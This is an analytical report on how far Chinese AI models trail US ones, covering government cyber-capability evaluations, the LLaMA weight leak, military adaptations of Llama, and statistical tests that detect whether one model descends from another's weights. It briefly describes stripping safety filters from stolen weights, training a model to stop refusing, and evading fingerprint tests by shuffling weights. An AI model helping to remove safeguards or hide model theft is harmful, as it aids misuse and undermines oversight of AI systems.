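CAISI belongs to a government that wants US companies to stay ahead. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", NIST reports. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its tasks include assessing "U.S. and adversary" systems and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

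Some of CAISI's choices and findings are evidence against a simple bias toward US models. It used a prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and reports that the scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower without it. It also found that GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. In its first DeepSeek evaluation, a US model cost 35 percent less than V3.1 for similar performance, but the cost comparison CAISI published seven months later mostly favored DeepSeek.

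Outside evidence is consistent with CAISI's estimate. Epoch AI's average lag of seven months for Chinese models comes from a different set of benchmarks and a similar statistical method. In cybersecurity, the UK's AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on its narrower tasks, as CAISI did. Outsiders still have to take CAISI's word that it chose its tests before seeing the results. CAISI could remove that doubt by publishing its list of tests before the next Chinese model comes out.

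PortBench is harder to check because only CAISI has the questions. Publishing them all, however, could make the test less useful. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which develops tests with CAISI, argues that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that governments need their own, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. CAISI could keep most of PortBench private and still publish a few old tasks or let another institute run the test. In May it promised a detailed description, but its July report describes the benchmark in a few sentences. V4 Pro trailed by nearly the same amount on ARC-AGI-2, whose questions come from an outside foundation, and this offers some reassurance about the PortBench result.

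CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models on its own servers, so its questions stay there. It tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, which means sending the questions outside its servers. Nothing suggests that either company has trained on them, but CAISI can be more certain that PortBench was new to V4 Pro than it can be about GPT-5.5.

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 20 points under CAISI's weighting, but the gap would be 14 points if all nine tests counted equally. CAISI gives each of the five domains equal weight and divides that weight equally among the domain's tests. ARC-AGI-2 and the security puzzles are each the only test in their domain, so each counts for a fifth of V4 Pro's result, three times as much as a maths test.

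Neither weighting suits every purpose. Weighting domains equally prevents three similar maths tests from dominating the result, but it also gives a lot of influence to a security score that CAISI partly estimated. Anyone can recalculate the average gap from the published scores, but recalculating the lag in months would require the results for each task, or at least the other models' scores on the same tests.

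## Cyber tests by the UK and US institutes

Armed forces can directly use language models that break into computer networks, so governments test this ability separately. The House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese models (2026) has an annex on the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). The lag also matters to defenders, because the developer of a closed model can give them early access, and they then have until an open-weight model catches up to repair their systems.

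A model's general score doesn't predict its cyber ability well. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to GPT-5.2 in general ability, a lag of six months, but comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, a lag of only four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the opposite pattern, with its largest gap in CAISI's tests on security puzzles.

### How UK AISI matched open-weight and closed models

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro trailed closed models by four to seven months. UK AISI gave open-weight and closed models the same tasks, matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results, and counted the months between their releases.

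The main set had 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technically minded novices to tasks for specialists with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

UK AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best cyber models even when it was new. The range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks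 than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a security skill or because it loses track of what it's doing over a long task.

The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That figure comes from internal tests, so outsiders can't check which models UK AISI matched. UK AISI warns that its results apply only to cyber capabilities. They also don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. UK AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly.

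The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full network run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, although repeated runs help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

A week after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's cyber abilities. They tested it on the simulated company network and on ExploitBench, which CAISI had also used for GLM-5.2. ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on known faults in Chrome. It gives credit for partial progress, and the top level is full control of the target. The table includes more exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

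| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4 percent | 32.2 percent | 76.2 percent on average |
| Top level on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 tasks | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 tasks on average |
| Average progress in the network | step 11 of 32 | step 17 of 32 | step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | not reported | 1 of 10 runs | up to 7 of 10 runs |

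K3's failure to reach the top level on any of the 41 tasks is unlikely to be bad luck. A model that could reach it on a tenth of such tasks would have only about a 1 percent chance of failing all 41. The single complete network attack is much weaker evidence, because one success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The average of 17 steps doesn't mean that K3 typically did half the work, because the steps differ in size, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out.

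The institutes call the assessment preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so its overall cyber rating depends on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the target. K3's one success shows that it can attack a small, poorly defended network once someone has given it access, but not that it could do the same against a company with a working security team.

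The institutes also tested the US models with their safety filters switched off. This is the right way to measure what the models can do, but ordinary customers can't get the same results.

The assessment doesn't name the leading US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), which makes the 44-point gap hard to interpret. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, published two weeks earlier, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 percent. The unnamed models averaged 19 points more than Mythos Preview, so they were probably newer or had a more favourable set-up.

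K3 scored only about 8 points below GPT-5.5, which was already public. The true gap may be slightly larger, because GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4 to 24.4 between the two reports. If GPT-5.5's score had risen by the same amount, K3 would have trailed it by about 12 points.

### Why K3 did worse than in general rankings

K3's cyber lag is roughly three to five months, about the same as its general lag on the ECI. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had matched with Opus 4.6 from February, and worse than GPT-5.5 from April. The estimate is rough because it places K3 by its score on one test. K3's results look surprisingly poor for a model that was third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July. The estimated lag suggests that much of the 44-point gap comes from how quickly US models improved in the spring, and not from an unusual weakness in K3.

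The Decoder offers another explanation. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, the training data would have included plenty of general knowledge, programming and agent work, but little advanced cyberattack work, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. K3 could then have learned most of what Claude can do but remained weak at advanced cyberattacks.

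This is a hypothesis. Nobody outside Moonshot knows what K3's training data contained, and the joint assessment didn't examine it. The Decoder cites the US models' strong results with their safeguards off as support, but those models would have done just as well whether or not Moonshot had distilled Claude.

K3 also trailed US models by a wide margin on the hardest FrontierMath problems. Cyber filters don't block mathematics, so they can't have caused that gap. K3 may be weaker on very hard problems of any kind, which would also explain why it made partial progress on ExploitBench but never reached the top level.

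Testers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving K3 two sets of equally hard security tasks, one that Anthropic's filters allow and one that they block. If filtered data left a gap in K3's skills, it should do much worse on the blocked tasks. If K3 has trouble with hard problems in general, it should do about equally badly on both sets.

The limit of 100 million tokens per network run may also have held K3 back, since it tends to write more than its rivals. In tests by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks that take experts 3.1 hours when it had 2 million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it had 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The joint assessment gives no results for K3 with a higher limit.

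Moonshot may also have given cyber skills little attention in training. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how much such training can matter. Z.ai attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai made this improvement in two months, without a new base model.

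### Later tests of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August and planned to release the weights two weeks later. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that in September CAISI judged it the best open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the frontier.

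Anthropic's tests are consistent with that figure. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview came out a little over four months before GLM-5.3. Anthropic has an interest in the finding because it competes with Z.ai and has called for regulation, but CAISI separately found a similar lag.

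GLM-5.3 was still behind the frontier in August, although it equalled Mythos Preview. The unnamed US models in the joint assessment had already scored well above Mythos Preview in July. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios weren't identical. ExploitBench is public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included some of the faults or their solutions.

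On one of Anthropic's internal tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent of tasks (4 of 100) and Mythos on 6 percent, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash didn't succeed on any, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Because GLM-5.3 had only four successes, this is weak evidence that it is better at these hacking tasks than V4.1-Flash, which came out later and ranked highly on LiveBench.

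In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a cyber version of the ECI (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). CAISI's estimate was four months, and part of the difference may come from the date the months are counted from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's best open-weight model" with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before October is March or April, around the launch of Mythos Preview. CAISI's four months go back to the same time if they are counted from GLM-5.3's release. Epoch AI also uses different benchmarks, which could explain the difference too.

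### The trend since 2025

UK AISI and CAISI published a chart of CAISI's cyber ratings since early 2025. The US and Chinese lines both rise, but the Chinese line stays below the US one. Chinese progress was slow at first. In November 2025, CAISI found a modest improvement in Kimi K2 Thinking, including on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 then each set a new record for open-weight models, all within about two months.

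| Model | Tester | Cyber lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | UK AISI | 6 to 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | UK AISI, short tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | UK AISI, short tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | UK AISI, network | just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | CAISI, as cited by The Straits Times | about 4 |
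| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Barry | 6 to 7 |

The lag has probably shortened since 2025, at least on short tasks. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were both about four months behind, so there is no sign that the lag shortened further between those two models.

The gap in cyber ability may not have shrunk even though the lag did, because the best models may now be improving faster. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could handle doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). A lag of six to ten months at the slower rate means the best models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the lagging models could, while a lag of four to seven months at the faster rate means 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

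But UK AISI's newer estimate covers the whole period since late 2024. If models were already improving that fast in 2025, frontier models handled tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long that year, and the gap has shrunk since.

Future tests may be harder to interpret because Chinese developers have started to limit cyber abilities on purpose. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent with Hy4. Neither institute appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro. If K3.1 Pro scored below K3, that could be because Moonshot limited it, and the company might still have a more capable version internally.

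## The record of leaked and released US weights

Finding out whether leaked weights helped Chinese developers requires knowing which files leaked, who used them and for what. Tests and rankings measure only how far Chinese models trail US ones. The one large publicly known leak of a US company's language model was Meta's LLaMA in March 2023. Meta openly released a better model four and a half months later, which limits how much the leak alone could have helped. There is no publicly confirmed case of a Chinese developer building on stolen weights from a frontier US model.

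### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, as four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. It described their design in a paper but gave the weights only to researchers who applied, under a license that ruled out commercial use. Meta said it would decide on each application individually, but Clark wrote in *Import AI 319*, the newsletter he writes alongside his work at Anthropic, that Meta was sending the weights to "seemingly anyone with a .edu address".

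On Friday, March 3, a link to the files appeared on the message board 4chan, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link led to a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta didn't deny the leak and defended its decision to share LLaMA with researchers. It also sent takedown requests, and at least one copy disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, but such requests can't remove the copies on people's own computers.

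CyberScoop reports that LLaMA was then the most powerful language model the public could download. It matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's much larger PaLM on benchmarks, though Clark noted that it did less well on the exam questions in MMLU. Hugging Face later tested LLaMA-65B on MMLU, and it scored about 64 percent. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in the same month as the leak, scored 86 percent, so the leaked model was well behind the frontier almost as soon as it got out.

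EleutherAI, a research group that trains and publishes its own open models, says that the leaked files did not include Meta's dataset or training software, and that Meta withheld both even when it later published weights openly.

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, and this time anyone could download the weights. The license allowed most commercial use. Chinese companies that wanted to build on a US model then had little reason to use the leaked one, since Llama 2 was newer and legal. The leak gave Chinese developers a Meta model to build on about four and a half months earlier than they could otherwise have had one, or less than that if Meta had already approved their application.

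### The dispute over Yi-34B

A developer can copy a model's design, or architecture, without copying its weights. The architecture specifies which calculations the model performs, in what order and with how many weights. A company can build a model with Llama's architecture, start from random weights and train it on its own data. The trained model will have different weights from Llama's, and the company has to pay for all of the training.

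01.AI says this is how it made Yi-34B, the first Chinese model to lead Hugging Face's leaderboard. In November 2023, a developer on Hugging Face's site noticed that Yi had "exactly" Llama's structure except for the names of two tensors, or blocks of weights, according to TechNode. The developer asked 01.AI to restore Llama's names. Richard Lin of 01.AI promised to do so, and said the company had renamed the tensors for experiments during training and had not changed them back before release. 01.AI also told Chinese media that Yi drew on the industry's best public results.

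Several news outlets treated the renaming as an attempt to hide where Yi came from. In February 2024 The New York Times made the stronger claim that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology, "training its system with new data to make it more powerful". A reader would take this to mean that 01.AI had continued training from Llama's weights.

EleutherAI replied that the newspaper had misread the discussion on Hugging Face. A tensor's name doesn't affect what the model calculates. It matters only because software looks for weights under particular names, so a model whose first layer is named "layer_1" won't load in a program that expects "layer_one". The developer wanted Yi to work with software written for Llama 2. EleutherAI had run into the same problem with several of its own early models.

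EleutherAI also argued that little of Llama's design originated at Meta, which had combined improvements that other groups had already published. One, a way of representing each word's position in a text, came from researchers at a Chinese company, Zhuiyi Technology, in 2021. Two others came from Google. A fourth, a change in the order of the calculations that makes training more reliable, came from several groups, one of which included Chinese academics and Microsoft Research Asia.

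01.AI published its technical report two weeks after the newspaper article. According to EleutherAI, the company wrote that a standard design is good enough and that the quality of the training data deserves far more effort. 01.AI had built its data-processing and training systems from scratch.

The rebuttal is convincing on the main point, since a request to rename two tensors is no evidence that 01.AI took Meta's weights. The claim that 01.AI trained Yi entirely on its own is less certain, because it relies on the company's own account. But both sets of weights are public, so anyone can compare them.

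01.AI did benefit from Meta's work in a smaller way. It could adopt a design Meta had already shown to work, and software that other people had written for Llama could run Yi once the names matched Llama's. This probably saved some engineering time, but it required only Meta's published paper and code.

### ChatBIT and other military uses

In other cases Chinese researchers did train Meta's weights further. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters investigation (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), described a June 2024 Chinese paper on a model called ChatBIT. Its six authors came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. They took a Llama model with 13 billion weights and trained it on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could gather intelligence and answer military questions.

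Published accounts disagree about which Llama model this was. Pomfret and Pang call it "Llama 2 13B" and date its release to February 2023, five months before Llama 2 was released. The Taipei Times (2024) version of the Reuters story calls it an earlier Llama 2 13B and gives no date. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* calls it Llama 13B. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, writes that the model is based on Llama 2, but also that Meta introduced it in a February 2023 paper and trained it on one trillion tokens.

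The date, the paper and the number of tokens all fit the first LLaMA. Meta trained Llama 2 on about twice as many tokens. Only the name points to Llama 2, and journalists could easily have confused the two similar names. ChatBIT was therefore probably built on the first, restricted model. If so, its developers most likely used the leaked files, because Meta is unlikely to have approved an application from a military academy. However, some of them worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University, and could have applied from there.

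ChatBIT was not a strong model by the standards of 2024. Cheung reports that it beat Vicuna-13B, another model built from Llama 13B, on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogues will tend to use military vocabulary, so it can score higher on both without becoming much more capable in general. In one example from the ChatBIT paper, both models were asked about the US Army Research Laboratory. ChatBIT correctly described the lab's work on AI, drones and cybersecurity, while Vicuna gave a wrong answer.

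Some news reports made ChatBIT sound much better than this. Tom's Hardware wrote that it performed at about 90 percent of GPT-4's level. According to Cheung, that figure was a claim about Vicuna, the model ChatBIT had beaten on military questions.

The adaptation also required little training. Cheung reports that Chinese military researchers customize Llama with a technique called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. For a block of weights with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million numbers, LoRA might add a 5,000-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-5,000 matrix. Training changes only the 80,000 numbers in these two matrices, about 0.3 percent as many as in the original block. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens in ordinary training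 and doubted that they added much capability.

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by China's army was unauthorized and broke its rules. According to Tom's Hardware, it also called the model outdated and the episode largely irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. Meta had an interest in playing the matter down, because US politicians were debating whether companies should publish weights. But it was right that the model was outdated. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B led Hugging Face's revised leaderboard in the same month as the ChatBIT paper, so Chinese military researchers who wanted the best available base model could have used a Chinese one.

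Other Chinese defense researchers used Llama 2, which they could download freely. Cheung describes a project at the state aircraft maker AVIC in which Llama 2 chose settings for jamming enemy radar and a second AI system made moment-to-moment adjustments. In a simulation, this raised the score for successful jamming by about 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO used the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 to control simulated troops. Meta's license forbids military use, but Meta has little power to enforce it once someone has the files. Chinese military research use of Meta's weights is therefore better documented for openly released models than for leaked ones.

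### How a comparison of weights can reveal descent

The Yi and ChatBIT cases raise the question of whether one model's training began from another model's weights. A computer can often answer this question, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University, presents tests for doing so.

The method relies on the fact that the order of some weights is arbitrary. Each layer of a language model calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, and a separate row of weights, called a hidden unit, produces each one. Shuffling these rows and adjusting the next step to match doesn't change the model's answers. When two companies train models from separate random starting points, there is no reason for the seventeenth unit of one to resemble the seventeenth unit of the other. But if one company continues training the other's model, each unit changes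 a little and keeps its position.

The test pairs every unit in a layer of model A with the most similar unit in the same layer of model B, using each unit only once. It then checks whether the paired units occupy the same positions. A random pairing would match every position once in 120 tries with five units, and once in 3.6 million with ten. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a partial match can be overwhelming evidence that the result isn't chance.

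Zhu and colleagues measure the match with Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of units and d is the difference in position between a unit and its partner. If there are five units and only the second and third are swapped, the squared differences add up to 2 and r is 0.9. For unrelated models, r should be close to zero. The program converts each layer's r into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the two models are unrelated, and then combines the p-values of all the layers.

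Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 models with the architecture of LLaMA-7B, which form 210 pairs. The test detected all 69 pairs that share a common ancestor, each with a p-value below 10^−307, too small for the computer to represent. The p-values of the 141 unrelated pairs were spread widely, as expected from chance alone. A tester could therefore set the threshold at one in a billion and still detect all 69 related pairs, while almost never accusing an innocent developer.

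Zero misses in 69 independent trials would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 4 percent. The 69 pairs here come from only 21 models in six families, so they are not independent and the uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The test still linked Llemma to Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training, equal to 37.5 percent of Llama 2's own training. To check that similar training does not cause false alarms, Zhu and colleagues also trained two models with the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The test did not link them.

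A thief who knows about this test could defeat it by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues designed another version for such cases. In many models each unit has two sets of weights, and a thief who shuffles one set must shuffle the other in the same way. The program matches units between the two models using each set in turn, then checks whether the two matchings agree. It still detected the relationship when the researchers tried to fool it by retraining individual layers from scratch. This version has no mathematically guaranteed false-alarm rate, but it behaved as it should on the 141 unrelated pairs. It can also compare models of different sizes and identify which layers they share.

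The researchers also applied the simpler test to a real leak, Miqu-70B from the French company Mistral, and found that it descended from Llama 2-70B. Two other models of the same design and size showed no relationship to Llama 2.

Comparing models' answers is a much less reliable way to tell whether one descends from another. CodeLlama was built from Llama 2, while Meta trained the first LLaMA separately, yet CodeLlama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the first LLaMA's did.

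The test finds no link between Llama 2 and the first LLaMA at the 7-billion-parameter size, so it could probably also show which of them ChatBIT came from, but running it would require ChatBIT's weights.

Other fingerprinting methods are less well calibrated. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measures how widely the weights vary in each layer of a model and compares the pattern from the first layer to the last. In *Who Built This Model?* (2026), Chen, Shang and Liu examined over 110 pairs of models and found that a method of this kind and two other older methods gave high similarity scores to models trained from the same base. But the three methods had difficulty telling pairs from the same series, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, from unrelated pairs, and one did worse than random guessing. This weakness matters for tracing a model to its maker, but less for detecting a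 leak, which usually depends on whether two models share a base.

False accusations are a more serious concern. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) write in *SELF* that existing fingerprints can have high false-positive rates, and that some let a dishonest developer fabricate evidence that a rival copied its model. Anyone who uses a fingerprint to accuse a Chinese developer should therefore choose a test with a known false-positive rate. If the US model is closed, outsiders would also have to trust the accuser's result unless a body such as UK AISI repeated the test with both sets of weights.

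### Why US developers might not find a match

Outsiders can't run these tests against Claude or GPT-6, but Anthropic and OpenAI can. They could download Kimi K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and compare it with every model they have trained, and the comparison requires no training.

No US developer appears to have publicly reported a match between its weights and a Chinese model's. US companies have often accused Chinese ones of distillation, so they would have a motive to publish stronger evidence. But a company that announced a match would be admitting that it had lost its weights, and it might prefer to tell only the government. They also may not have tested for a match. Their silence is modest evidence that the Chinese models now available for download are not retrained copies of US ones.

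It is much weaker evidence against theft in general, because a developer could use stolen weights in other ways.

| What the developer does with stolen weights | Would comparing weights reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Retrains the model and publishes the result | Very probably |
| Retrains the model and sells access to it as a closed service | No, though tests of its answers might |
| Trains a separate model on the stolen model's answers | No |
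| Studies the model to improve its own designs | No |
| Runs the model internally, for example to write software | No |

A US developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI could in principle use the method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) to test whether a closed Chinese model such as Qwen4-Max was built from its weights. The method searches for unusual prompts that make the original model consistently favor one word fragment over another, then checks whether the suspect model does the same. In tests with five base models and about 700 suspects, it recognized most descendants and produced almost no false positives. The company running the suspect model might prevent such a test by limiting requests or withholding details of the answers.

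Training a separate model on a stolen model's answers would be harder to detect, so a careful thief might choose this method. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count such a model as independent, because its weights start from different random values.

### Known thefts and the letters from Ro Khanna

Reuters reported in October 2026 that there are only a few known cases in which someone may have stolen a model's weights (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training on their models' answers.

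Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and for details of their defenses. He warned that the theft of one advanced model could wipe out the US lead over China. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters and don't appear to have published answers since. Full answers would improve the record considerably because they would cover failed attempts as well as successful ones.

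Official US accusations have mostly concerned model outputs rather than weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes the September warning about distillation from the FBI and two other agencies. In their introduction to the House Homeland Security Committee's November report, the chairmen wrote that Beijing was using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap. They cite federal findings that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect US models' answers. The report has a classified annex, so the government may know of other cases.

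*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, described Chinese efforts to recruit researchers, smuggle chips and train on US models' outputs. Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, treated the theft of weights as something China may want to attempt and did not cite a case in which it had succeeded.

Two other incidents sometimes come up in discussions of stolen AI, but neither is known to have involved frontier weights. In March 2026 the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, became public. The tool passes a user's requests to Claude and carries out the model's commands, while Claude's weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls. Lohn notes that Chinese readers of the code would have found a routine that Anthropic used to poison models built to copy its product. The leak could have helped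 rivals build better tools around their own models. The trade-secret case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, concerned files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers.

Few thefts are known, but weaknesses in the companies' defenses make that less reassuring. In December, ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) summarized a Financial Times report that rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND. A company at level three can withstand ordinary cyberattacks but is vulnerable to the most capable state spies. The ratings came from two unnamed people familiar with the assessments. OpenAI said it protects its models with several layers of security, and Anthropic said that defending against advanced state-backed attackers would require more investment.

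The more likely a theft is to become public, the more reassuring it is that none has been confirmed, but nobody knows how likely that is. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a Chinese group has stolen a frontier model. The lack of a public case should lower that estimate to about 9 percent if 90 percent of such thefts become public, but only to about 44 percent if 20 percent do.

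### What the record can show about acceleration

The LLaMA leak is the best case for measuring an effect on Chinese progress, because its date and contents are known. But nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without it. The best available substitute is to set bounds on how large its effect could have been.

A Chinese team that began working with the leaked weights in March 2023 could otherwise have started with Llama 2 in July, so the leak gave it a head start of at most four and a half months. This assumes that Meta would have released Llama 2 on the same date anyway, which is the weakest point in the argument. If the leak persuaded Meta that restricting its weights was pointless, some of the benefit that Chinese developers got from Llama 2 was also due to the leak. It is unclear how much the leak influenced Meta's decision.

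A head start for one team does not necessarily narrow the gap between countries. The LLaMA files were on public torrents, so US researchers could use them too. Experience with LLaMA may have helped both sides about equally, which would have left China's lag mostly unchanged.

The leaked model also went out of date quickly. Eight months after the leak, Yi-34B, which has roughly half as many weights as LLaMA-65B, scored 76 percent on MMLU, about 12 points higher. If 01.AI's account of how it trained Yi-34B is correct, a Chinese company could by then make a better model than LLaMA from scratch. In Epoch AI's data, Chinese developers' longest lag of recent years came after the leak, and they did not surpass GPT-4 until May 2024. The lag might have been longer without LLaMA, but nothing in the data suggests a sudden gain.

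LLaMA therefore can't explain much of the Chinese progress of 2025 and 2026. Its lasting contribution was probably indirect, in that engineers learned to train models by working on it and developers built software around Llama's design. Chinese developers would have had both benefits from Llama 2 a few months later.

An undetected theft of a recent model could have had a larger effect, and the history of LLaMA is weak evidence of how likely that is. Lohn argues that China had limited reasons to steal models until recently, when models began to offer an advantage in cyberattacks and companies began to withhold some of them, such as Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. If he is right, most of the public record covers years when a Chinese intelligence service had less reason to try.

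## What stolen frontier weights would give a Chinese developer

There is no publicly known case of a Chinese developer using stolen frontier weights, so analysts can only estimate how much they would help. Some think one theft could eliminate the US lead, while others expect it to change little. By a rough calculation, a single stolen model would close a seven-month lag at once, but the lag would return within about seven months unless the developer could build on the model, use it to speed up research or steal another.

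### Four uses of stolen weights

The quickest use of stolen weights is to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), explains that weights combine the results of all the spending on chips, data and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, someone with the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it, and it may be possible to work out the architecture from the weights.

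A Chinese developer could also use the stolen model to train other models. Chinese developers can already train on the answers of US models offered as a service, but the US company can charge for each answer, refuse requests and close accounts. A developer with the weights would face none of these limits. The service's filters don't come with the weights, and the developer can train the model to stop refusing. The developer can also see the probability the model gives every possible next fragment of text, which can teach another model more than the finished answer alone.

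A developer could also train the stolen model further. Z.ai improved GLM-5.2 a great deal in two months without a new base model, so a Chinese company might be able to improve a stolen model similarly. The result would depend on the company's own training methods and on whether it had the base model or only the finished assistant, which may be harder to change.

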